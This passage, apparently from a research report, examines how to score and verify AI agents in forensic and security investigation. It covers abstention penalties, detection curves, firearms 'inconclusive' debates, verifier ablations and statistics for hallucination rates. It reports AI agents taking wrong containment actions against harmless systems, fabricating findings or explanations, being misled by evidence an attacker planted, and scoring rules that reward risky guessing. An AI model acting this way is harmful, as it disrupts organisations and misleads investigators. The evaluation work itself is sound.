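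An experiment tested whether the usual scoring discourages caution by giving four models a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention a penalty. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
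|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even though the questions stated the penalty for an error.

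SimpleQA questions have one short answer each, whereas an investigation report contains many findings. The simplest way to extend the scoring to a report is to add up the points for its findings. The example report has 12 true positives and four false positives, so it scores 12 − 4 = 8 points at a threshold of 0.5, zero at 0.75 (the same as an empty report), and −24 at 0.9. But the agent was right about one of the four false positives, the scheduled task, which was marked wrong because of a gap in the answer key. With a corrected key, the report would score 10, 4 and −14 points. That one gap lowers the score by 2 points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 10 at 0.9, so a severe penalty requires a very good key.

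### From one score to a curve

Another way to handle doubt is to let the agent report everything it suspects, with a confidence attached to each finding. The reader can then decide where to stop. Suppose the example agent had done this:

| Findings counted | Number | True positives | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Confidence of 70% or more | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
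| All | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0.60 |

The false positive in the second row is the scheduled task, which the agent had read straight from the disk. The report now has three scores instead of one, and with more levels of confidence they would form a curve. Going from the second row to the third adds two true findings and three false positives. A responder with time to check the extra findings might accept that, while someone preparing a disciplinary hearing would probably use only the first row.

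Researchers in medical imaging draw such curves for doctors and programs that search scans for tumours. When there is one verdict per patient, they usually use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of sick patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. This requires counting true negatives, which nobody can do for individual tumours or for findings. The free-response ROC curve does not need them. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* defines its vertical axis as recall, the share of all tumours found, and its horizontal axis as the number of false positives per case. The example agent's single case gives the points (0, 0.30), (1, 0.50) and (4, 0.60).

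Patients with many tumours influence this curve more than patients with one. The chest X-ray study corrects for that by weighting each tumour so that each patient's weights add up to 1. An investigation benchmark could do the same for cases with long answer keys.

The horizontal axis has no upper limit, because a reader can always add another false mark, so the area under the curve is hard to use as a summary. *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection* describes a common alternative, averaging the recall at several fixed numbers of false positives per image. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a study of brain scans, instead plots recall against the share of healthy people in whom the program marked anything. That share can't exceed one. For an investigation agent, the equivalent of healthy people would be cases in which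 nothing happened.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If an agent's 90% findings are right more often than its 70% findings, the curve will be useful even if both numbers are far too high. The penalty rule also depends on the numbers themselves, because an agent that says 90% and is right 60% of the time will answer when it should abstain. An agent can also be well calibrated, meaning its confidences match how often it is right, and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

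Some forensic agents already have a crude version of these confidences. VERDICT can label a claim a "hypothesis" instead of confirming it, and it confirms that a program ran only if two kinds of evidence agree. Scoring its confirmed findings alone, and then with its hypotheses included, would give two points on a curve.

### Cases with nothing to find and nothing to prove

VERDICT's developers also use two negative controls, described in the *VERDICT Accuracy Report*. The first is an artificial case with no malicious activity, so the correct output is no findings and the verdict "no evil". Any finding of wrongdoing in this case is false, so the scorer needs no rules for matching findings to an answer key.

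The second is the disk with encryption software, for which the expected verdict is "indeterminate". Criminals use such software to hide files, but other people use it to keep documents such as tax returns private. An agent that calls the disk suspicious fails, even if everything it reports about the software is accurate. This case tests for overclaiming, whereas the clean case mainly tests for invented findings.

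On the encryption disk, "undetermined" is the right answer and should earn full marks. Under the penalty rule, Kalai and colleagues treat it as a non-answer, which is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. A scorer can distinguish a correct "undetermined" from a non-answer only if the person who built the case knows what the evidence can establish, as well as what happened.

An agent that rarely reports findings could pass both controls, so the controls are useful only alongside cases with something to find, such as the NIST hacking case.

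### Agents that act too soon

Restraint matters more when an agent can act as well as report. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this with simulated attacks on a company. The attacker sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen login, moves to a second computer, reaches the data and tries to steal it. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, and submit a report. It can also isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. These containment actions stop an intruder if the agent picks the right target, and disrupt the company's work if it doesn't. The attacker also plants text in some of the evidence to mislead the agent.

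Barnes scored the actions and ignored what the reports said about them. Each of four models played the same 40 scenarios:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence on the target | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 54.2% | 9.0 |
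| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. They also acted against harmless targets, and Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks. The fourth column supports this, since even DeepSeek took almost half of its actions without first looking up trusted evidence about the computer, domain or user involved.

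The percentages in the third column, which Barnes calls false positive rates, are the shares of episodes with at least one wrong action. An episode can contain several actions. The models took 0.42 to 0.44 wrong actions for every correct one, so roughly three actions in ten were wrong, which is still far too many for a system that can cut off a company's server. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to act. Barnes had no human responders for comparison, and all four models date from 2025.

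The scoring rule may contribute to the problem if an agent is trained on it. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a half-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of one-third, so an agent can raise its expected score by isolating a computer it thinks is probably harmless. Once it reaches the cap, further mistakes lose no more points. The two models that acted most often got the highest total scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted least, got the lowest. Barnes acknowledges that an agent can score well while failing operationally, and advises against relying on the total score.

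Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest false positive rate, but it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 episodes, all of which contained a real attack. It took a wrong action in 18 (72%) of the 25 episodes in which it acted. The equivalent figure is 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Most of Claude's apparent advantage over DeepSeek therefore comes from the episodes in which it took no action, and the scoring doesn't penalise it for letting those attackers continue.

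### "Inconclusive" in the firearms laboratory

Critics of abstention fear that an agent will look careful by avoiding the hard cases. Forensic scientists have argued over the same problem for years. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two spent cartridge cases and decides that the same gun fired both (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination), or that the comparison is inconclusive. American judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit it as evidence, so how researchers count the inconclusive answers can affect that decision.

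Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, gave 228 working examiners a total of 1,811 comparisons with known answers:

| Truth | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 1 | 59 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 572 | 323 | 900 |

This table gives three possible error rates for the 900 pairs from different guns. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives 5/577, or 0.9%. Keeping them in the total without calling them errors gives 5/900, or 0.6%. Counting them as errors gives 328/900, or 36%. Examiners correctly eliminated 99% of the pairs they decided, but only about 64% of all the pairs they saw. An innocent gun owner would care about the 64%, because it shows how often the examination would clear the gun.

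Both ways of counting an inconclusive answer have some merit. Guyll and colleagues consider it neither right nor wrong, because it makes no claim about the guns. *Blind testing in firearms*, which reports on a laboratory's quality checks, compares it to the detection limit in a drug test, below which the instrument can't give a reliable reading. Other researchers would count it as an error whenever the marks were clear enough for a decision, but then somebody has to judge what was clear enough. If a panel of experts decides that a pair can't be resolved, an examiner who resolves it correctly would be marked wrong.

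Some of the inconclusive answers in the study probably reflected examiners' habits or laboratory rules more than unclear marks. Some examiners often gave them for pairs from different guns, while others rarely or never did, and some laboratories forbid eliminations based only on a gun's individual marks. About 85% of the inconclusive answers were for pairs from different guns, so in practice an inconclusive answer was evidence in the suspect's favour. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such answers to the defence.

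In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) report a much worse result from a 2023 test in which none of the bullets in question came from the suspect gun. Leaving aside one bullet that was easy to rule out, 19% of examiners' answers wrongly matched a bullet to the gun and 48% were "inconclusive". The testing company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common response. Excluding the inconclusive answers, the error rate rises to about 37% by the published counts (the paper gives "as high as 35%").

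One examiner in that test had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed the laboratory no longer allowed it, and so gave the nearest definite conclusion, which was wrong. This is only one person, but Kalai and colleagues expect the same behaviour from a model on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Telling caution from failure

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) that a method that always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero but is useless. They recommend publishing the whole table, with a row for each true state and a column for each answer, instead of looking for the correct error rate. Readers can use the table to calculate any of the competing rates, but two rates aren't enough to reconstruct it.

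A shorter way to report this is to give coverage, the share of questions or cases the agent decided, next to the error rate among those decisions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions and was wrong in 57% of its answers, while o4-mini answered 97% and was wrong in 79%. In OpenSec, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out containment in 62.5% of episodes and took a wrong action in 72% of those. Those two figures are harder to mistake for good judgement than a false positive rate of 45%.

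Scurich and Albright would replace the inconclusive category with a confidence rating on every comparison. Examiners could no longer hide hard cases by calling them inconclusive, and researchers could see how accuracy changes with confidence, much as they can on the free-response curve. An agent could also rate its confidence in each finding, although a reader who needs to act will still have to choose a cut-off.

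Agents can also give a reason for each "undetermined". For every kind of evidence, VERDICT records whether it read the data, failed to read it, never received it or doesn't support that kind of evidence. An agent may be unable to tell whether a USB drive was plugged in because its software failed to read the relevant records, in which case the developer has a fault to fix. If it read all the records and they don't settle the question, "undetermined" is justified. A scorer can check such reasons against the log of the agent's actions, as GroundEval does for claims that a record doesn't exist.

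The most direct way to test whether an agent was right to abstain is to make it answer. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to always give its best guess, its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right by about 6, so only around one in ten of the extra answers was correct, which means most of its abstentions had been well judged.

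## Does checking findings remove errors or only remove findings?

Many developers put a software check between an agent and its report to stop guesses from reaching the reader. This lowers the number of fabrications, but so would deleting a third of the report at random. A check is worth having only if it rejects false findings much more often than true ones, so evaluating it requires counting how many of each it rejects.

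### What each kind of check can catch

The simplest check requires a citation. Mulder, the winner of the Find Evil! competition, numbers every tool call in a permanent log. According to its documentation, the server rejects any finding that cites a number missing from that log. This stops an agent from citing a search it never ran, but the example's invented address could still pass if the agent cited the number of a log search it did run.

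Cyber Triage recommends a stronger check, an automatic query that uses the path or time of each item the AI names to confirm that the item is in the data. This would catch both fabrications in the example, but not a false statement about a real item. For instance, Claude told Cyber Triage that some shortcut files from another machine were harmless because the machine's name, co1bld, looked like that of a Microsoft internal build machine. The name was in the files, but Claude admitted when asked that it had no source for its explanation.

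Software can also run a tool again and compare the output. This exposes altered or miscopied results, but not an error the tool makes every time. The faulty program that placed a drone over the Strait of Hormuz would have placed it there again. *witness* can rebuild a whole case from saved tool output, which lets people audit the case but does not show that its conclusions are right. In one test, it reproduced three accepted findings, ten rejections and the final report exactly.

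The main check in *witness* requires each finding to name a record, a field and the value in that field, and a short program compares that value with the record. If the agent gives a parent process as 1233 and the record has 1332, the program rejects the finding. Exact comparison can also reject a true finding. Windows keeps only the first 14 characters of a program's name in the memory structure that the tool reads, so the record shows "subject_srv.ex", and *witness* rejects a finding about subject_srv.exe. The agent can resubmit the finding with the shorter name, but if it gives up, a correct finding is lost.

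An accurate quotation can still be used to support a wrong conclusion, so *witness* has a second test. For each type of finding, the developer of *witness* lists evidence that would disprove it. For example, a claim that a process contains injected code fails if a memory scanner checked that process and found none. If nobody ran the scanner, *witness* holds the claim back and names the tool the agent needs to run. This can catch some overclaims if the developer anticipated the right evidence. In a published test, one such rule correctly rejected 168 claims that an internal address was an outside control server. But the two computers' connection tables contain no outside addresses, so this test could not show whether the rule accepts true claims. Only small artificial tests show that it would.

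A second language model can be used to check any inference, including the step from a USB drive to stolen payroll files. Mulder looks for evidence against each finding and for other explanations before it writes its report. But two models may make the same mistake. In AuditBench, most of the models sometimes raised the same false alarm, so a second model might well have approved it. The developer of *witness* also objects that a second model "can be talked out of a correct refutation".

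Human reviewers can in principle catch any of these errors, but they get tired and miss small discrepancies. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read about a 2.8% improvement in image captioning and reported it as 6.2%. A model-based verifier caught the error, which the researchers think a person would probably have missed. They report no test of this, but it makes sense to have software check the numbers so that reviewers can spend their time on the inferences.

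### The example report after a check

Suppose a check compares the names, addresses and files in the example report with the records. It rejects the invented address and the nonexistent file. It also rejects three true findings, because the agent wrote out long program names that appear shortened in the records. The overclaim about the USB drive passes because the drive is in the log, and the scheduled task passes because it is on the disk.

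| | Unverified baseline | Verified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 16 | 11 |
| True positives | 12 | 9 |
| Findings that match nothing in the key | 4 | 2 |
| Fabrication rate | 2/16 = 12.5% | 0/11 = 0% |
| Precision | 12/16 = 0.75 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| F1 | 24/36 = 0.67 | 18/31 = 0.58 |

The verified agent is better by fabrication rate and precision, and the unverified baseline is better by recall and F1. To choose between them, a reader has to decide how much harm a false finding does compared with the good that a true one does. Give each true positive 1 point and deduct $c$ points for each unmatched finding, as in the penalty rule for guessing. The unverified baseline scores $12 - 4c$ and the verified agent scores $9 - 2c$. With a penalty of 1, the baseline wins by 8 to 7. With a penalty of 3, the verified agent wins by 3 to 0. They tie when

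$$12 - 4c = 9 - 2c, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{3}{2} = 1.5$$

The 3 is the number of true findings the check removed, and the 2 is the number of false ones. The same division works for any check:

$$c_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{\text{true findings removed}}{\text{false findings removed}}$$

Findings that the check leaves in the report don't affect the break-even. For example, adding the scheduled task to the answer key would raise both versions' scores but leave the break-even at 1.5. Comparing the two versions therefore requires reliable labels mainly for the findings that the check removed.

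The effect of this check is also hard to distinguish from chance. Deleting five of the 16 findings at random would remove at least two of the four unmatched ones about 37% of the time. One report isn't enough to show that a check works, even when the fabrication rate drops to zero.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test compares an agent with and without the check and changes nothing else. Elastic, a security software company, compares language models in a similar way, changing only the model and keeping the same agent, tools, data and prompts. It logs each tool call with its inputs and results, and it hides the models' names from whoever grades the answers. To test a check, a researcher would also keep the model fixed, give both versions of the agent the same budget and run both on every case.

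One of Elastic's scoring rules would bias a test of whether checking removes errors. The rule limits an answer to 6 points out of 10 if it lacks the tool calls its task required. This cap is sensible for choosing a model, but it means a check that enforces citations would improve the score even if it removed no errors. A test of a check should grade whether findings are true separately from whether they have citations.

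The researcher also has to choose between applying the check to saved output and running the agent again. Saved output lets the researcher compare the same findings with and without the check, so any difference is due to the check. But it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection. The agent may correct the finding, as *witness* prompts it to, or drop it. New runs include these responses, but also a lot of random variation.

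*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) measured that variation by running an agent that looks for security holes in web applications five times on each of eight applications. The agent found the known hole in all five runs on four applications, in four runs on one, in three runs on another, and in no runs on the remaining two. A single run with a check and a single run without it could therefore easily differ by chance alone.

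*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) shows how three runs can mislead. Its agent attacks deliberately insecure web applications and reports the weaknesses it finds. In a pilot with three runs per version, every run of the full system had higher precision than every run without its verifier. If the verifier made no difference, this would still happen one time in 20, and a complete separation in either direction would happen one time in ten. The pilot had five versions, so there were ten possible pairs, and chance alone would produce about one complete separation among them. Moutesidis withdrew the conclusion and wrote down the design of a larger study before running it.

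Finally, a grader has to label the rejected findings as true or false without knowing which ones the check rejected. In Moutesidis's later study, a model graded 561 candidate findings, with the 34 rejected ones mixed in. The grader also needs all the evidence. An earlier version of the pilot's grading file included only a summary of each finding's evidence, so the grader marked findings as false if their proof was stored elsewhere. This made the full system look like the worst version, and the ranking changed completely after Moutesidis fixed the error.

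### What other baselines add

The essential baseline is the agent without its check. But a model-based check uses extra computation that the agent might have put to better use, so a second baseline gives the agent the same extra computation without the check. Duarte and colleagues' repeated runs suggest how this second baseline might perform. A single run found 68% of the holes in the eight applications on average. Accepting a hole found in any of five runs raised that to 75%, while requiring all five to agree lowered it to 50%. The effect of the extra computation therefore depends on the rule for combining runs.

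Extra computation helps only if the agent uses it. Duarte and colleagues also tried a plain agent, which used the same model without their software to direct it. They allowed it 200 steps per run, and it used 59 on average. In 24 of its 30 runs, it stopped because it considered itself finished.

The money for a check could instead go toward a better model. Duarte and colleagues replaced MiniMax-2.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 on a standard Python test of a different kind of security hole. The share of safe cases wrongly flagged fell from 42% to 14%, and the share of real holes found rose from 85% to 95%, at 6.2 times the cost. A check rarely improves both figures, so an expensive one should be compared with a model upgrade.

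Testing a fixed procedure without a language model shows whether the task needs a model. In the ABF-Bench tests, a simple tracing program found more of the stolen money than any agent. In Duarte and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the full system found 19 of 30 known security holes in 25 applications, while Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns, found none. Semgrep reported 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions of the code.

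Having a human analyst work on the same cases would show whether the agent's errors are worse than current practice. That is expensive, and cheaper substitutes can be hard to interpret. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) presents Heimdallr, an agent that looks for flaws in programs that control cryptocurrency. Its developers ran it in three public contests, where it reported 131 possible flaws. In the only contest with final results, they submitted just the flaw that Heimdallr had reported with the most confidence. The judges confirmed it, which put Heimdallr at about 19th out of 548 human participants. That ranking doesn't show how many of the other 130 reported flaws were real.

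### HunterAgent with and without its verifier

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains from a check. The system reconstructs an intrusion from logs that the intruder has partly deleted. A language model proposes the next link in a chain of events, for example that a web server started a command shell. A fixed program then looks for a surviving record that confirms the link, such as a network record with the same addresses and ports.

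If no record confirms a link, HunterAgent gives it a penalty that reflects how unusual the link would be. It keeps these links separate from confirmed ones and labels them as leads. It abandons a chain when the total penalty passes a limit, and it can end the search by reporting "insufficient evidence". Zhao and colleagues set the limit by deleting links from records of harmless activity and measuring the penalties for rebuilding them.

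Their main measure of invention is the path hallucination rate:

$$\text{path hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{reported chains with at least one impossible link}}{\text{all reported chains}}$$

A link is impossible if it breaks the rules of the operating system, for instance if a program runs before anything has started it. Links that are possible but false don't count, so the rate can miss many fabrications. The measure also favours HunterAgent, because HunterAgent's search already discards any link in which an effect comes before its cause. Security analysts who didn't know which system had produced each chain mostly agreed with the automatic labels. This supports the labelling, though the definition is still narrow.

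The paper's headline result is a fall in this rate from 61.5% to 6.4%. The 61.5% is the rate for a different agent, ReAct, which has equivalent search tools but decides for itself when to use them. A closer comparison keeps the rest of HunterAgent and replaces the fixed verifier with a language model that reviews its own proposals. The table shows the results on 40 attacks that the researchers staged. Every system that includes a language model uses GPT-4o.

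| System | Recall | Precision | Path hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 78.4% | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| HunterAgent with self-review | 76.1% | 64.8% | 28.6% |
| HunterAgent with the fixed verifier | 82.7% | 91.3% | 6.4% |
| HunterAgent without a language model | 48.6% | 82.1% | not given |
| SLEUTH, an older system based on rules | 18.5% | 99.1% | 0% |

Replacing self-review with the fixed verifier accounts for about 22 of the 55 points in the headline result, which is still a large improvement. Recall also rose, including by 1.4 to 6.1 points on the three public datasets, probably because this verifier works during the search. When it confirms one link and not another, the search can follow the better chain, whereas a filter on a finished report can only delete findings. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version without any review, so the full effect of checking is unknown.

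Zhao and colleagues also tried weaker models on one of the public datasets. With Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4o, recall fell from 81.5% to 72.0% and precision from 90.4% to 85.0%, while the path hallucination rate rose from 7.0% to 11.9%. They conclude that the verifier protects precision whichever model proposes the links. The results are consistent with that, but without a run of the weaker models with no verifier, we can't tell how much it helped. All the models in this comparison date from 2024.

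The verifier depends on the available evidence. When the researchers removed 70% of the log records, HunterAgent's recall dropped to 27.3%, its precision was 84.0%, and 95.7% of investigations reached the cost limit. Finding much less is the right behaviour when the evidence is gone. Forged evidence did more harm to precision. When an attacker who knew the system planted false network records, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7% and the path hallucination rate doubled to 14.6%.

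### What checks remove in other experiments

Several other studies from 2026 report enough data to count both the errors and the true findings that a check removed. They are ablations, experiments that take out one part of a system to see what it contributed.

*MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design. Its system reads public reports on malware and assigns labels from a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The researchers passed a model's saved decisions on 55 reports through a set of fixed rules, which removed 25 false labels and three true ones. In one case, the model had chosen a label for sending stolen data over an unusual channel, but the passage it cited didn't name any channel. Average precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384 because the rules left most of the false labels in place. The answer key may omit techniques that a report describes, so a few of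 the 25 could have been correct.

Moutesidis separated a model-based verifier from the fixed rules that decide what to accept. Four versions of the agent had both parts, one or neither, and each ran ten times. Testing the parts both together and separately matters when they do the same job, because removing only one may appear to make no difference. (*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) includes tests that remove parts together for the same reason.) With only the fixed rules, the agent removed no false findings. With only the verifier, it removed 10 false findings and 1 true one, by the published rates. With both, it removed 14 false findings and 5 true ones.

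One of those five was a real account takeover that the agent had carried out. The verifier required an exact quotation as proof, but another part of the software had blacked out the relevant text to protect login details. Some of the system's basic, always-on filters also marked five genuine findings as false, and the verifier restored three of them.

Moutesidis set an advance target of showing with 95% confidence that the full system keeps at least 90% of true findings. The system kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few findings the true share could be as low as 87.5%, so the result missed the target. A Claude model graded the findings of an agent that also ran on Claude, and the planned human grading has not been done yet.

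Heimdallr's verifier looks for safeguards elsewhere in the code, merges duplicate reports and discards attacks that depend on unrealistic assumptions. It was tested with six models on 30 projects that human auditors had already examined. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised precision from 23% to 53% but lowered the share of known flaws found from 92% to 79%. About 92% of the lost findings were of medium or low severity, 8% were of high severity and none were critical. This breakdown is useful because losing three trivial findings is less harmful than losing one that reveals a backdoor.

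*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) adds a step that analyzes the code's structure. For one class of memory bug, this step raised precision from 0.58 to 0.80 but lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57.

The table puts these results on one scale. The figures for Moutesidis, Heimdallr and the memory bugs are calculations from published rates.

| Check | False findings removed | True findings lost | False removed per true lost |
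|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues, fixed rules | 25 | 3 | 8 |
| Moutesidis, verifier only | 10 of 57 (18%) | 1 (1%) | 10 |
| Moutesidis, verifier and rules | 14 of 62 (23%) | 5 of 81 (6%) | 3 |
| Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 15% | 17 |
| Heimdallr with GPT-oss-120B | 74% | 23% | 6 |
| Structural analysis, memory bugs | 71% | 18% | 3 |
| The invented example | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 0.7 |

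In every real experiment in the table, the check removed more false findings than true ones, usually several times as many. So these checks do remove errors, but they also remove some true findings. The answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested had the same effect on factual questions.

The last column is the inverse of the break-even penalty. Heimdallr's verifier is worth using with Claude Sonnet 4.5 if a false alarm does more than one-seventeenth as much harm as a true finding does good. Most auditors would probably accept that. The check in the example is worth using only if the penalty is above 1.5, so it is much worse than any of the real checks.

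However, the last column also depends on how many errors the agent made before the check. Without its verifier, Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more than three false findings for every true one. The example agent had 12 true findings and only four unmatched ones. A check that removed the same shares as Heimdallr's, 77% of the false findings and 15% of the true ones, would remove about 3.1 false findings and 1.8 true ones from the example report. That is fewer than two false findings removed for each true one lost, compared with 17 for Heimdallr.

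Heimdallr's results follow this pattern. The ratio was highest, at about 20, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a precision of 14% without the verifier. It was lowest with GPT-oss-120B, which had the best precision without the verifier, at 37%. If agents keep becoming more accurate, a check that is clearly worthwhile today could start to remove more good findings than bad ones, so developers would need to repeat the comparison with each new model.

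### When the judge sees a gain and a person doesn't

These ratios are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them, and Duarte and colleagues found a reason to worry about the labels. Their system examines each route, an address where a web application accepts requests. In the full version, the agent must state what the route should guarantee and then construct a request that would break that guarantee. In a simpler version, it only names a weakness and gives a reason.

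The stricter version produced an average of 77 reports per test case, compared with 119 for the simpler one. A language model checked samples of the reports against the code and confirmed 50.8% of those from the stricter version and 40.5% of those from the simpler one. These figures suggest that the extra step removed mainly errors.

A security expert then reviewed 100 of the model's decisions without seeing its answers. The expert and the model both treated 73 of the reports as claims about access rights. Of these, the expert confirmed 42% from the stricter version and 43% from the simpler one, while the model had confirmed 50% and 43%. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's review doesn't reproduce the gain in precision. The sample is small enough to hide a real improvement, but the model may also have been more likely to confirm reports because they had a detailed argument.

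There is better evidence that the extra step didn't discard reports at random. The simpler version found 18 of the 30 known holes, and the stricter one found 19 with a third fewer reports. If each hole had appeared in one report and the step had kept 77 of every 119 reports at random, only about 12 of the 18 would have survived. The two versions ran separately, though, so there is no list of removed reports to label. The safest conclusion is that the step cuts reviewers' reading by a third without losing known holes.

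Duarte and colleagues also ran their system on the repaired version of each application. Of the 19 holes it had found, it stopped reporting 17 after the repair but still reported the other two, which were no longer there. Comparing results before and after a repair is a good test for any check, because the two versions of the code are nearly identical but the right answer differs.

### Checks without a controlled comparison

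There is much less evidence for the forensic agents themselves. Mulder's published runs on the NIST data leakage case all used both the citation check and the phase that argues against the findings, so the results show how well the whole system works but not what either check contributes.

The scripted test of *witness* doesn't show how many findings a working agent would lose or correct. In the introduction to *find-evil*, the predecessor of *witness*, vinayvobbili said they planned to publish hallucination rates on labelled cases with and without the tool, but the introduction reports on only two computers.

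According to the SANS Institute, nobody had a rubric for grading an autonomous forensic investigation, so the Find Evil! judges devised their own, and several wrote software to test the agents. They compared agents that differed in much more than their checks.

A controlled test of Mulder would be fairly quick to run. Its runs with Claude Opus 4.6 took between 68 and 79 minutes each, so ten runs with the citation check and ten without it would take about a day on one machine. Labelling the rejected findings would probably take longer.

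## How far does a rate from a few known cases carry?

In the example, a software check reduced the agent's fabrication rate from 2/16 to 0/11. The developer could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of zero. But buyers want to know how often the agent will invent findings in their own cases, and eleven findings from one office computer provide little evidence of that.

### What zero out of 11 can show

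Suppose each finding has a probability $p$ of being a fabrication and the errors are independent. The chance that all of $n$ findings are genuine is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that invents one finding in ten would still produce 11 genuine ones in a row 31% of the time. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

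For 11 findings, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/11} = 0.238$. At 95% confidence, zero fabrications in 11 findings is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%, almost twice the agent's 12.5% rate without the check.

For larger samples, the limit is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$.

| Findings, none fabricated | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
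|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| 27 | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The second row fits DeepSIFT's 27 verified findings. To show a rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 findings without a single fabrication.

A small count above zero leaves the true rate just as uncertain. The unverified baseline had 2 fabrications in 16 findings, which gives a 95% interval from 1.6% to 38% by the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson). A developer may have better evidence than the count, though. If testing has confirmed that the software rejects every address missing from the logs, invented addresses will be rare however few findings the agent has made.

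### Why cases are the sample

The calculation assumes independent errors, but findings from one case are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the clock setting on a disk will get every timestamp wrong, and another may get 30 findings right because the disk is simple. A buyer with a different kind of case would learn little more from all 30 findings than from the first.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if results from the same case are no more alike than results from different cases, and 1 if they are always the same. With $m$ results from each case, $n$ results carry about as much information as

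$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated attempts at the same task. If findings within a report were as closely related, the example's 16 findings would be worth about two. Their correlation may well be different, but even a modest one shrinks the sample a lot.

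The simplest way to allow for this is to resample whole cases, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Suppose researchers run the unverified agent on ten cases and get 16 findings from each. It invents two findings in the office case and six in another, where it misread a file, and none in the other eight. The overall rate is 8/160, or 5%. To get an interval:

1. Draw ten cases at random from the ten, returning each one before the next draw, so some cases appear twice and others not at all.
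2. Keep all the findings of each drawn case together, and divide the fabrications by the findings.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

A draw that includes the worst case twice and the office case once has 14 fabrications, a rate of 8.75%. About 11% of draws include neither case and have a rate of zero. The interval runs from 0% to 12.5%. Treating the 160 findings as independent would have given roughly 2% to 10%, a narrower range than the evidence supports.

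*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five attempts at each. Intervals that treated every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 75 attempts gave only about as much information as 33 independent ones.

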